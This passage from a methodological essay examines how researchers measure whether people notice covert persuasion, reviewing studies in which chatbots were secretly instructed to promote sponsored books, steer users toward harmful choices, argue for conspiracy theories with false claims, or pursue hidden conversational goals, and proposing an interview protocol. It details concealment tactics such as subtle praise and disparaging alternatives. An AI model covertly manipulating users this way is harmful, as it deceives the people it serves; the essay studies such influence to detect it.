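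These results probably differ because of what the participants needed to believe. A conformity experiment depends on participants thinking that the other people are real, because otherwise they feel little social pressure. Someone deciding whether to lie about a die roll knows what she rolled and what she will earn, whatever the researchers say they are studying. So before worrying about suspicious participants, a researcher should ask whether the behaviour depended on the belief they doubted. This may also help explain why, according to *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, suspicious participants in several studies behaved as if the deception had worked.

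### Should researchers keep using probes?

Barrett's group concludes that suspicion is probably a problem in psychological research. They offer a guide to the decisions involved in measuring it and call for experiments to develop and validate better tools. As a first step, they suggest journals require researchers to describe the probe and how they scored it, and to justify keeping or dropping particular answers.

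Chester thinks researchers should stop using probes to decide whom to exclude until someone has validated them, though he sees a place for them in pilot studies. He shares the concern that the questions create suspicion. He also worries that dropping suspicious participants may remove many members of groups that scientists have exploited in the past, who have good reason to distrust researchers.

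Chester doesn't give figures for this, but even a moderate difference in distrust between groups could change a sample considerably. If 40% of one group and 10% of another report suspicion, excluding those participants will turn an evenly split sample into one with 40% from the first group and 60% from the second. The result would describe a more trusting population than the one the researcher recruited, and readers couldn't tell this from the average.

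I think Chester is right about exclusions. Even with the most thorough procedure Blackhart and colleagues tried, excluding people by their answers would leave in about half of the informed participants. It would also introduce bias by dropping people after random assignment. The researcher needs a better design if suspicion strongly affects the behaviour, and has no reason to drop anyone if it doesn't.

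Researchers still have reason to ask. Barrett's group is right that publishing a probe's wording and all the answers gives other researchers something to test. Questions asked after the main measurements can't alter them, and the answers do no damage unless the researcher uses them to choose the sample. If probes were banned, participants would be just as suspicious, and researchers would lose one of the few signs of it.

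### Designs that don't sort people

A researcher can use the overall rate of noticing without deciding who noticed. Suppose a message shifts opinions by an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale, and 10% of participants noticed the attempt to persuade them. For those people to account for the whole effect, they would have to have moved by 60 points while nobody else moved at all. If the interview missed half of the people who noticed, so that the true share is 20%, they would still have to have moved by 30 points. In general, the required shift is

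average effect / share who noticed.

If the people who noticed would have had to shift implausibly far to produce the whole average effect, most of it must have come from people who didn't notice, even if the researcher can't tell who they were. In Page's experiment a shift that large was possible, because about 30% of the students could produce the whole average by moving 4.6 points on a scale that allowed 6. The calculation still needs a good estimate of the share who noticed, but misclassifying individuals matters less if the researcher can correct the total for misses and false alarms.

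Olivier Klein told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers could also run a second version of a study in which participants know the expected result and are told to act in line with it. He thinks demand characteristics probably play a role if both versions produce the effect.

That inference is too strong, because people can often imitate an effect that is also real. Most people can act as if they were in pain, but this doesn't show that hospital patients are acting. It is more informative when people who know the expected result try to produce it and can't, because then other participants probably didn't produce it just by being helpful.

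The researcher can also tell one randomly assigned group that the study is expected to raise people's ratings and another that it is expected to lower them. The difference between these groups estimates how far a wish to help can move the ratings. If this difference is much smaller than the original effect, demand is unlikely to explain that effect. Participants don't have to admit they guessed anything, and the researcher doesn't have to exclude anyone.

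Experimenters can also control awareness directly. In an early experiment that Shanks describes, Sidis placed people so far from a card that they saw only a blurred spot where a letter or number was printed. They thought they were guessing, but they named the character much more often than chance. Because Sidis made the cards unreadable for everyone, he didn't have to select people or trials with low awareness, so regression to the mean can't explain his result.

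Researchers have tried the same approach with conditioning by showing the pictures very briefly, hiding them from conscious vision, placing them away from the centre of gaze, or keeping participants busy with another task. According to Kurdi and colleagues, these experiments have largely failed to find that attitudes change without awareness. The experiments avoid the problems of sorting, but a display that prevents awareness may also prevent some of the unconscious processing that the researcher wants to study, so a failure to find an effect is less decisive than it looks.

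## What have AI persuasion studies found when they asked people what they noticed?

Researchers who study persuasion by chatbots usually include only a question or two about whether participants noticed the influence, near the end of a long survey. Some ask participants whether they saw any bias, some wait for them to mention a hidden motive, and others ask for a rating. A "15% noticed" from one study and a "29% noticed" from another may therefore measure quite different things.

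### A chatbot that promotes books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave 2,012 American e-book readers a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and let them choose one to receive after the study. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books they displayed "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that searched the catalogue for five books at a time, one of them sponsored:

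- **Placement:** The sponsored book came first, but every book kept its original description.
- **Active persuasion:** The chatbot wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to push the sponsored book hard without revealing that it was sponsored.
- **Concealed persuasion:** The chatbot also had instructions to be subtle, so that participants wouldn't notice any bias.
- **Labelled persuasion:** The chatbot pushed openly. The researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a label.

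In the survey afterwards, participants answered yes or no to "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" The search group got the same question about the search interface. Anyone who said yes then saw a list of all the books from their session and had to pick the ones the assistant seemed biased towards.

In the main text, Salvi and colleagues describe the first question as about bias or promotional steering, but the question participants saw mentioned only bias. A participant who noticed the chatbot strongly praising one thriller might have taken this for enthusiasm, or for the recommendation she had asked for, and truthfully answered no. Another might have answered yes because the search page seemed to favour bestsellers.

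The rest of the survey may have affected the answers too. In the chatbot groups, 11 other items came first, including whether participants had felt in control and whether they were satisfied with their book. Participants who had just agreed with both may not have wanted to add that the chatbot was biased. But all participants had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and a questionnaire before the task had asked whether they worried that AI influenced their decisions more than they realised. That could have put some of them on their guard.

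| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Sponsored share of the books they named | Composite score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

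The researchers ran the concealed and labelled groups about two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two sets are not fully randomized. But the participants came from the same source and met the same entry requirements, and the differences in book choice are large.

### Two answers in one score

The last column shows what Salvi and colleagues call detection accuracy. A participant's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. For example, someone who names two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. The group's figure is the average of these scores, which is roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by their accuracy. For active persuasion, that is 0.223 × 0.801, or about 18%.

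Few people reported a bias, but those who did could usually say which way it went. The composite of 18% doesn't show this, because it could also have come from a group in which 90% reported bias but named books at random and were right about 20% of the time. Nearly everyone in that group would have been suspicious without knowing what the chatbot was promoting.

Salvi and colleagues write that fewer than one in five participants under active persuasion managed to identify the promoted books, but the 17.9% composite is an average score, not a share of participants. The share who named at least one sponsored book must be at least 17.9%, because no one can score above 100%, and it can't exceed the 22.3% who reported bias. For concealed persuasion, the corresponding range is 9.5% to 14.6%.

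Most of the 59 people in the concealed group who reported bias had probably noticed something real, because 68% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with 24% and 38% in the two placement groups. The first question alone would make hidden persuasion seem no more noticeable than ordinary product placement, since the concealed group's 14.6% was not significantly higher than the rates in the placement groups.

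Only people who had said yes got the second question. Everyone else scored zero, including anyone who could have identified the book the chatbot kept praising but didn't think of the praise as bias. Salvi and colleagues could have tested for such unreported knowledge, as the inattentional blindness experiments did, by asking all participants which book the chatbot seemed to prefer.

### What was there to notice?

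The transcripts suggest what participants could have noticed. Under active persuasion, the chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books, and far more likely to contain superlatives or emotional language. Under concealed persuasion, the average difference in length was 29 words.

The chatbot also made the other books look worse, by adding warnings or describing them blandly. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether a participant chose a sponsored book, though the relationship may not be causal because the chatbot decided when to use them. The second question could miss both tactics. A shopper asked which books the chatbot was biased *towards* will probably think of the one it praised, and may not think of the four it made sound dull, particularly if she had never heard of them.

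Participants would also have struggled to recognise the pattern from a single set of recommendations, because any good bookseller might be much keener on one book out of five. A participant would need to see several sets, or already know the books, to tell that the chatbot's enthusiasm was unrelated to her taste.

### No group without a bias

All five groups saw a biased selection. It was least biased in the two placement groups, where about 11% of participants reported bias. Some of them may have correctly noticed that certain books always came first. Others may have had a different bias in mind, or said yes because they thought that was the expected answer.

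The books they named suggest that most people in the search group hadn't identified the promotion, since their 24.4% is close to the 20% expected from guessing. The chatbot placement group's 37.6% is above chance, but it comes from only 43 people. The sponsored book was also first in each set, so anyone who guessed the first book they remembered would have done well without noticing anything.

The accuracy figures therefore partly substitute for a control group. Suppose that everyone who reported bias either knew which books the chatbot was promoting or guessed with a 20% chance of being right. The share who knew would then be (0.801 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%, under active persuasion, and 60% under concealed persuasion. These are about 17% and 9% of all participants in those groups. But a participant might have worked out the answer from the list by remembering which book had received the longest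 speech, without thinking of it as bias during the session.

The researchers could have measured the false-alarm rate directly by including an unsteered group. With 400 people in it, about the size of the existing groups, they could have estimated a rate of around 10% to within three percentage points.

### When participants already know about the promotion

The labelled group provides a rough check on the hit rate. The researchers told these participants that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and the labels identified which ones. Only 39.9% then said they had noticed any bias.

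Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Participants may also have thought that an openly labelled advertisement isn't a bias. Or they may have missed the warning and the labels; the survey didn't ask whether they saw them. If most of them saw a label, many people who know that a chatbot is promoting something will answer no to this question.

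Participants' choices after the debriefing give some support to the researchers' explanation. They had already chosen between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and they could change their minds once they knew about the sponsorship. In the labelled group, 23 people switched from the book to the money and 3 switched the other way, so the share keeping the book fell by 5 percentage points. The fall was about the same in the active and concealed groups. If people in the labelled group had already learned everything that mattered from the labels, the debriefing should have affected them less than the others. However, the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, so even someone who had read every label might have switched out of annoyance.

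The formula from the wine study, p = (R − F) / (H − F), can estimate how many people really noticed. The table uses two hit rates and two false-alarm rates. The lower hit rate comes from the labelled group, and the higher false-alarm rate treats every report in the chatbot placement group as false.

| Hit rate (*H*) | False-alarm rate (*F*) | Share who noticed, active persuasion | Share who noticed, concealed persuasion |
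| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 22% | 15% |
| 100% | 10.7% | 13% | 4% |
| 39.9% | 10.7% | 40% | 13% |
| 39.9% | 0% | 56% | 37% |

The estimate in the last row is probably too high. Some people in the labelled group may not have known about the promotion, and people who catch a chatbot secretly promoting a book are probably more likely to call it biased than people who were warned. But even without that row, the estimates for active persuasion range from 13% to 40%. The paper's claim that the vast majority of participants failed to detect any steering accurately describes their answers, but whether it also describes what they noticed depends heavily on what they understood by "bias".

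The study shows that the chatbot influenced people who said they had noticed no bias. Active persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over placement. Only 22.3% reported bias, so even if persuasion changed all of their choices, at least 12 points must have come from people who said they had noticed none. Some of those people may have noticed bias and not said so.

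The same calculation is inconclusive for concealed persuasion. That effect was 13.8 points, and 14.6% of people reported bias, so those people could account for all of it. But the chatbot would have to have changed the choice of almost every one of them and of nobody else, which is hard to believe.

### Waiting for people to mention it

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In the financial version they chose things like a fitness tracker, and in the emotional version they decided how to deal with problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers didn't ask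 them about bias or hidden motives.

A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly tried to steer people towards one of the harmful options, and a third agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. In the financial tasks, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases with the neutral agent, 61% with the manipulative agent and 60% with the one that had the list.

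At the end, participants answered two open questions, one about whether the agent had been helpful and one about their overall impressions. The researchers counted the people whose answers to the second question mentioned signs of manipulation, such as the agent seeming to have an ulterior motive. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the percentages and group sizes.

| Agent | Financial tasks | Emotional tasks |
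| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0% (0 of 40) | 2.6% (1 of 39) |
| Manipulative | 13.2% (5 of 38) | 8.1% (3 of 37) |
| Strategy-equipped | 28.9% (11 of 38) | 9.8% (4 of 41) |

These percentages are best read as minimums, because participants were counted only if they volunteered a suspicion in answer to a question that didn't ask for one. Someone who found the agent pushy could have written instead that it was fast and polite.

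Only one of the 79 people who talked to a neutral agent mentioned a hidden motive. If false alarms are that rare, the formula reduces to p = R / H, where p is the share who noticed a motive, R is the share who mentioned one, and H is the question's hit rate. Because H can't exceed 1, p is at least as large as R, and it could be much larger. The open question about swapped faces identified only a little over half of the people who had noticed, even though it asked about noticing more directly than Sabour and colleagues' question did. If their question had a hit rate of 50%, about 26% of people noticed the manipulative agent's motive in the financial tasks, and 58% noticed the strategy-equipped agent's.

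The minimum isn't exact, because the groups are so small. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 7%, a group of 40 people would produce no mentions about one time in twenty. The paper also doesn't report whether the researchers who read the comments knew which agent each participant had talked to. A researcher who knew that the agent was manipulative might read a comment like "It seemed very keen on the expensive one" as a sign of manipulation.

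For the same reason, the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% shouldn't be given much weight. It amounts to six people and isn't statistically significant. Still, familiar sales tactics could plausibly be easier to recognise than a quiet preference for one option. For instance, the strategy-equipped agent used urgency in 3% of its messages in the financial tasks but in only 0.3% in the emotional ones, where it relied more on making people feel good.

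Participants in the financial tasks could also check the advice against the budget and list of requirements in each situation's description. An agent that recommended a tracker above the budget contradicted that description. Someone advised by an agent to avoid a difficult friend for a while has no such standard, and the advice might even be good. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the influence was more covert in the emotional tasks. That may be true, but people may also have found it harder to put a vague unease into words.

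The researchers also infer from the helpfulness answers that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. In the financial tasks, 87% found the manipulative agent helpful and 79% the strategy-equipped one, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. But people can find an adviser helpful and still suspect that it wants to sell them something. The comments are better evidence because they are about motives, but they don't establish that participants had identified the right motive. Someone who thought the agent was collecting personal data might have been counted along with someone who realised that it was pushing the subscription.

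### Asking for a rating instead

Ratings avoid forcing people to choose between yes and no, but their meaning is often unclear. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The system argued for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. In the first of four experiments (1,092 participants), belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

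Participants then rated the AI on a scale from −2 to 2, with "unbiased" at one end and "biased" at the other. The average was 0.14 when the AI promoted the theory and 0.19 when it debunked it, not a significant difference. Yet an automated fact-check rated 26.5% of the AI's checkable claims as false when it promoted theories and 11.8% when it debunked them. A second experiment, with a standard version of the model, found a larger gap in false claims (22.8% when promoting and 4.5% when debunking) and again no significant difference in perceived bias.

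The bias ratings are weak evidence about whether people can tell when an AI is misleading them. The AI argued for one side throughout in both groups, so a participant who thought about its one-sidedness could reasonably give it the same bias rating in either group. Participants were paying attention to how the AI behaved, because they rated it as clearly more collaborative when it promoted the theory.

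Successful persuasion may also lower the rating. Someone who has come to believe a theory has no reason to call the AI biased for saying it was true, unless he thinks it left out the other side. Because every participant talked to an AI that argued for one side, the experiments don't show how people would have rated a balanced conversation. Costello and colleagues describe both versions as "similarly unbiased", but averages near the middle of the scale could also come from a group that was split or had no opinion.

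*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used a more specific rating. Its 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six groups, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, which was harmful in two groups and meant to benefit the user in the other two. In the remaining two groups, the chatbot had no hidden incentive, so the study has the kind of control conversation that Salvi and colleagues lacked.

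Participants rated how manipulative the chatbot had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The question explained that this meant "they had a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards". This tells participants that the chatbot may have had a hidden incentive, so the question belongs at the very end of a funnel. But the two control groups read the same words, so a difference between the groups can't come from the wording alone.

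The question also combines a fact with a moral judgement. Someone who realised that the chatbot was steering her towards better habits might not call this manipulative. The fact seems easier to agree on. When two trained annotators read 17 of the conversations, they gave identical ratings in 76% of cases for how far the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive, but in only 35% for how manipulative it was. Participants might also give clearer answers if the researchers asked what the chatbot had been trying to get them to do.

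Before giving any of these ratings, participants answered an open question about "whether your view shifted and what influenced your thinking". Of the questions here, this one comes closest to asking whether people were aware of being influenced. Salvi and colleagues asked whether the chatbot was biased, but not whether the bias had affected the participant's choice. Shen and colleagues also measured each person's belief before and after the conversation, so they could compare the person's own account with the measured change.

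That comparison still wouldn't show whether someone was right about why their answer changed. People's ratings shift a little from one time to the next without any persuasion, and a person who credits "new information" may be describing what the chatbot told them in order to steer them. Comparing groups would be more reliable. If people steered by a chatbot with a hidden incentive changed their ratings more than the control groups did but mentioned the chatbot no more often, they probably didn't recognise all of its influence.

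### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these studies asked about a session that had just ended. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment in which the persuasion lasted two months. Of the 3,160 participants, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

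Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

These figures measure attitudes, so a small effect doesn't show how many participants noticed the chatbot's slant. Participants might have recognised the slant and ignored it. They might equally have noticed nothing, because the policy hardly ever came up or because a few sentences in the middle of another task made no impression.

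The three groups would, however, be well suited to measuring how many people notice the influence. Researchers could ask everyone whether the chatbot had ever argued against their view on the policy. The share of yes answers in the group with the unmodified chatbot would be the false-alarm rate. The share in the open group would approximate the hit rate, since everyone in that group had something obvious to report. If 70% of the open group, 25% of the covert group and 15% of the unmodified group said yes (invented figures), the estimated share of the covert group who noticed would be (25 − 15) / (70 − 15), or 18%.

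The hit rate would be too high, though, because someone who has just had a whole conversation about a policy will remember it better than a remark from six weeks ago. The question would therefore miss more people in the covert group, and the true share would be higher than 18%. Asking some participants each week would reduce this problem, but it could also make them suspicious.

### Comparing the results

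The table lists studies that asked specifically about noticing or counted reports of it. No study in the table combined a direct question, a check on what people noticed, and a control conversation without steering. Sabour and colleagues had the control conversation but counted only spontaneous mentions, while Salvi and colleagues asked directly and checked the answers but had no unsteered group.

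| Study | Type of question | Comparison group | Share who reported noticing | What the answer measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes or no: any bias? If yes, towards which books? | Placement without persuasion; nobody unsteered | 22.3% active, 14.6% concealed, 39.9% labelled; 10.7% to 11.7% with placement | A slant in the recommendations, then the response the chatbot wanted |
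| Sabour and colleagues, financial tasks | Open question on overall impressions; researchers counted mentions | Neutral agent | 13.2% manipulative, 28.9% strategy-equipped; 0% neutral | A hidden motive, if the person chose to mention it |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional tasks | The same | Neutral agent | 8.1% manipulative, 9.8% strategy-equipped; 2.6% neutral | The same |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Rating from −2 to 2, unbiased to biased | AI arguing for the opposite side | No share; averages of 0.14 (promoting) and 0.19 (debunking) | A general impression of fairness |
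| Shen and colleagues | Open question on what influenced the person, then a rating from 1 to 7 for manipulation | Chatbot without a hidden incentive | No share; the question produces a rating | The effect on oneself, then a hidden motive |

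## How can the interview be adapted to a recorded AI conversation?

When a chatbot tries to steer someone, researchers can save the whole conversation. Page had to trust his students' memories of when they noticed the pairing. A researcher with a transcript can ask a participant which message made her suspicious, and then read that message. If she says the assistant kept recommending an insurance plan after she turned it down, the researcher can check whether it did.

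The transcript may also contain remarks that participants made before anyone questioned them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) includes a conversation in which a chatbot posing as a human friend mentions eating leftover pizza. The user asks how it can eat pizza if it's an AI, so the interviewer doesn't need to ask her later whether she noticed that claim.

Silence in a transcript is much weaker evidence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 238 people talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim and, after its third reply, displayed a warning that it could be manipulative. These people questioned or challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages. That is about 89 messages, so at least 149 of the 238 people never did so. A researcher who looked only for open challenges would have missed most of the people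 who had been shown the warning.

In recorded conversations, the amount of influence can also vary between participants. Page showed every student each syllable 18 times, but a chatbot might promote its product in ten replies to one person and in two replies to another. The chatbot may also react to suspicion. Smith and colleagues instructed theirs to back off when a user resisted, so people who noticed the influence early may have the mildest transcripts. Anyone comparing those transcripts could wrongly conclude that heavy pressure is harder to notice than light pressure.

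In some studies, participants expect persuasion. Someone who has agreed to debate a chatbot already knows that it will try to change her mind, so answering "it was trying to persuade me" doesn't show that she noticed a hidden influence. The interviewer has to ask about whatever the researchers hid, such as which product the chatbot was promoting.

Rereading is the most serious problem. During the chat, a participant is busy typing and thinking about her own question, so she may notice that the insurance plan came up six times only when she scrolls through the conversation afterwards. The repetition she notices is real, but she wasn't aware of it when she made her decision.

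### Accounts before and after a reveal

Yun and colleagues had 22 adults chat with a companion called "Day" for about a month, averaging nearly nine sessions each. Participants knew that Day was an AI that mimicked human behaviour, but not that it had goals for each conversation. The researchers instructed Day to explore a subject in depth on some dates, and to change topics and learn new things about the user on others. Eighteen participants experienced both versions.

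A 40-minute *staged disclosure interview* followed, in which the researchers revealed how Day worked in steps:

1. For 20 minutes, participants went through their own chat history, highlighted anything they found notable and explained why. The interviewer asked only brief clarifying questions and revealed nothing about Day.
2. For 10 minutes, they read anonymous excerpts from other people's chats, and the interviewer asked whether they saw similarities with their own.
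3. In the remaining time, the interviewer showed them Day's notes about them. These included a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them, a list of shared memories and Day's goals for the conversation. The interviewer then asked how this changed their view of past chats.

Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of its persistent questions. The reveal changed how all 22 saw their conversations. One said he'd had no idea that Day had conversational goals, and another now thought Day had been the "mastermind".

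The method is most useful when it records an explanation that turns out to be wrong. One participant believed that Day had learned not to dig deeper with them, then realised after the reveal that this version of Day never dug deep with anyone. Others had noticed a change in Day but thought it was having an off day. If the researchers had asked only after the reveal, these people might have said they had noticed the strategy, when they had actually noticed its effects and misunderstood the cause.

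However, the 11 of 22 isn't a rate of noticing. Everyone talked to a Day with a strategy, so there is no comparison with a Day without one, and any chatbot that asks a lot of questions might seem to have an agenda. The interview also began with the transcript, so participants never gave an account from memory alone, and some may have formed the impression while rereading. Two researchers coded the interviews for who seemed to be in control of the conversation and settled disagreements by discussion. That suited their research question, but a study of noticing would also need to code when each suspicion first arose.

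The second stage could help in studies where a single conversation can't reveal the pattern. A shopper who sees a chatbot recommend the same thriller to five strangers with very different tastes will understand at once what it was doing. But the excerpts reveal the influence, so they should come after all the questions about noticing.

### Labels during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested what happens if people learn about the manipulation while they are still chatting. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pushed them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Of these, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM, an interface that tags manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tagged reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and explains which hidden aim it may serve.

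The labels came from the chatbot's own plans. Before writing each reply, it had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, which the interface displayed. Such plans are useful even if participants never see them, because they show researchers what the chatbot was attempting in each message, although the message may not have carried out the plan.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without labels, and 3.3 points with them. So people in the unlabelled group probably didn't know everything that the labels revealed, or the labels would have made little difference. But they may have sensed some influence. One of the 12 people who tried an early version reported "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The labels may also have created a demand effect, since they imply that participants ought to resist.

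The study illustrates how disclosure changes people's accounts. Participants rated how biased the advice was from 1 to 7, then rated it again after the researchers revealed the hidden aim.

| Group | Bias rating before disclosure | Bias rating after disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 4.30 | 5.28 |
| Labels | 5.55 | 5.85 |

The unlabelled group's rating rose by almost a full point after the conversation had ended. If the researchers had asked only after the disclosure, they would have found a gap of 0.57 points between the two groups instead of 1.25.

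Before the disclosure, Smith and colleagues also asked everyone to describe what the assistant had been trying to achieve. Answers from the unlabelled group could show how many people worked out the aim without help, but the researchers used the question only for exploratory analysis and report no results. The question also came just after participants had rated a statement that the advice "pushed me toward one particular conclusion", which is a strong hint.

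In the interviews about the early version, the moderator scrolled back to a message from before the first label and asked whether it read differently now than it had at the time. This question is worth copying because it lets people say they have changed their minds without choosing between looking perceptive and looking gullible.

### A protocol for a chatbot with a hidden aim

The protocol below combines these two methods with the older experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a chatbot helps people choose a laptop and has secret instructions to sell them an extended warranty.

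The researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. The first talks to the chatbot that has secret instructions to sell a warranty. The second has a *control conversation* with the same chatbot on the same topic, but without those instructions. The third talks to the warranty-selling chatbot after the researchers have explained its aim, so that they can estimate how often the questions identify people who know about it.

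*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) shows why the control conversations matter. At least half of the people who talked to a personalised chatbot rated its sycophancy, or excessive agreement, at 5 or higher on a 9-point scale, and so did at least half of those who talked to a standard chatbot. The average ratings did not differ significantly (4.39 and 4.60). Without the standard chatbot for comparison, the ratings might have suggested that people had noticed the personalised chatbot adapting to them.

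Participants make their purchase decision after the chat and before the interview, so that the interview questions can't affect it. The interview has six steps, and participants can't go back to change an earlier answer.

1. **Open questions, without the transcript.** "What was the conversation like? Did anything about it stand out?" An answer that mentions the warranty here has had no help from the interviewer.
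2. **The assistant's goal.** "What did the assistant seem to be trying to do?" Participants answer in their own words, then choose from a shuffled list that includes finding the best laptop, selling a more expensive model, selling an extra, collecting personal information, and none of these.
3. **Direct questions about noticing.** "Did the assistant seem to favour any product or choice? If so, which?" Participants say how certain they are, and whether they thought so during the chat or only since the questions began. A separate question asks whether it affected what they chose. Everyone, including those who noticed nothing, then guesses which choice the assistant might have favoured.
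4. **Marking the transcript.** Participants reread their conversation and mark any message in which the assistant seemed to be steering them. For each one, they say whether they thought so when they first read it, later in the chat, or only now. They also say what they did about it, and can state that there is nothing to mark.
5. **Disclosure.** The researchers explain that some participants talked to an assistant with secret instructions, which is true whichever group the person was in. Participants say whether they think theirs had any, and what they were. The researchers then reveal the actual instructions.
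6. **A final account.** Participants describe how they now see the conversation and whether any message reads differently. The researchers store this separately from the earlier answers.

Steps 1 to 3 need slightly different wording because participants in the informed group might think it pointless to repeat what the researchers told them. Adding a sentence such as "please include anything you already knew" would help, but everyone should see it. Otherwise, the hit rate will be based on a different question from the one the other participants answered.

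The session ends with a full debriefing. Shen and colleagues, whose chatbot Smith and colleagues adapted, told participants what the hidden incentive was and that the study was about covert influence. They also kept extreme and illegal harms out of the conversations, a sensible limit for any study that deceives people about the advice they get.

### Deciding who noticed

Researchers should write the scoring rules before they collect data. In the laptop study, they might count a participant as having noticed the influence if, before seeing the transcript, she says that the assistant was pushing the warranty and that she thought so during the chat.

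| Answer | When the thought occurred | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It kept coming back to the warranty" (step 1) | During the chat | Noticed the aim |
| "It wanted me to buy the expensive laptop" (step 2) | During the chat | Suspected a different aim |
| "Maybe it favoured the warranty?" (step 3) | Since the questions began | Did not notice at the time |
| "Helpful and quick" (step 1), then marks four messages about the warranty (step 4) | While rereading | Did not notice at the time |

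A looser rule could also count the second person, since she realised the assistant was selling something. Both results are worth reporting if the researchers chose the main one in advance. The rules should also cover people who contradict themselves, for example by saying at step 3 that they noticed nothing and at step 4 that they had been suspicious from the third message.

Two coders should score the answers without knowing which group a participant was in and without seeing the transcript, since repeated mentions of warranties would reveal the group. After they finish scoring, someone else can check the details participants reported against the transcript. If a participant says the assistant offered her a discount on the warranty and it never did, she may be guessing or thinking of another conversation. An accurate detail makes it more likely that she was paying attention, but it doesn't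 show when she became suspicious.

The same applies to the marked messages. Suppose that the assistant promoted the warranty in 4 of its 12 replies, and a participant marks three messages, all of them promotional. The chance of doing this by picking three replies at random is

(4/12) × (3/11) × (2/10) = 1/55,

or about 2%. So she can almost certainly recognise the promotion now. But if outsiders mark the same transcript just as well, her marks add nothing to her word about when she noticed.

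The marks are more useful for finding out what people noticed. Participants might mostly mark the fourth mention of the warranty, which would suggest that repetition made them notice the influence. They might instead mark messages from control conversations, where the assistant was only enthusiastic. Researchers should compare such patterns cautiously, because the chatbot's later messages depend on the participant's earlier replies.

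### Correcting the count

The formula from the wine study then corrects the share of people who report noticing:

true share = (reported − false alarms) / (hit rate − false alarms).

As an illustration, suppose that 22% of the people in the hidden-aim group report noticing, and so do 5% of those who had control conversations. Suppose also that the questions identify 52% of the people who know. The estimate is then

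(0.22 − 0.05) / (0.52 − 0.05) = 0.17 / 0.47 = 36%.

These inputs don't come from a single study. The 22% is close to what Salvi and colleagues found when their chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, the 5% is invented, and the 52% comes from the students whom a confederate had told about a fake personality profile. The result is therefore not an estimate for any real chatbot. It depends heavily on the hit rate:

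| Hit rate | Estimated share who noticed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 18% |
| 79% | 23% |
| 52% | 36% |
| 40% | 49% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 22% | 100% |

The same 22% could mean that fewer than one in five people noticed or that most of them did. The estimate becomes more sensitive as the hit rate falls, because each report then represents more people who said nothing. A hit rate below 22% would give an estimate above 100%, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. With a hit rate of 52%, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 10% lowers the estimate from 36% to 29%.

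Sampling error makes the result less precise. The 52% hit rate was estimated from only 69 people. With that estimate and 400 people each in the hidden-aim and control groups, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 49%. If the hit rate were known exactly, the interval would still run from about 27% to 45%.

A larger informed group would reduce the sampling error, but its hit rate could still be the wrong one to use. The 79% in the table comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who told 497 people that a chatbot intended to persuade them. At the end, 393 (79.1%) recalled this disclosure. That rate measures how well people remember a statement they read before the chat. People who work out the aim alone may be less likely to report it, in which case the estimated share who noticed is too low. It is therefore better to publish a table like this one than a single corrected figure.

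### Language models as interviewers and coders

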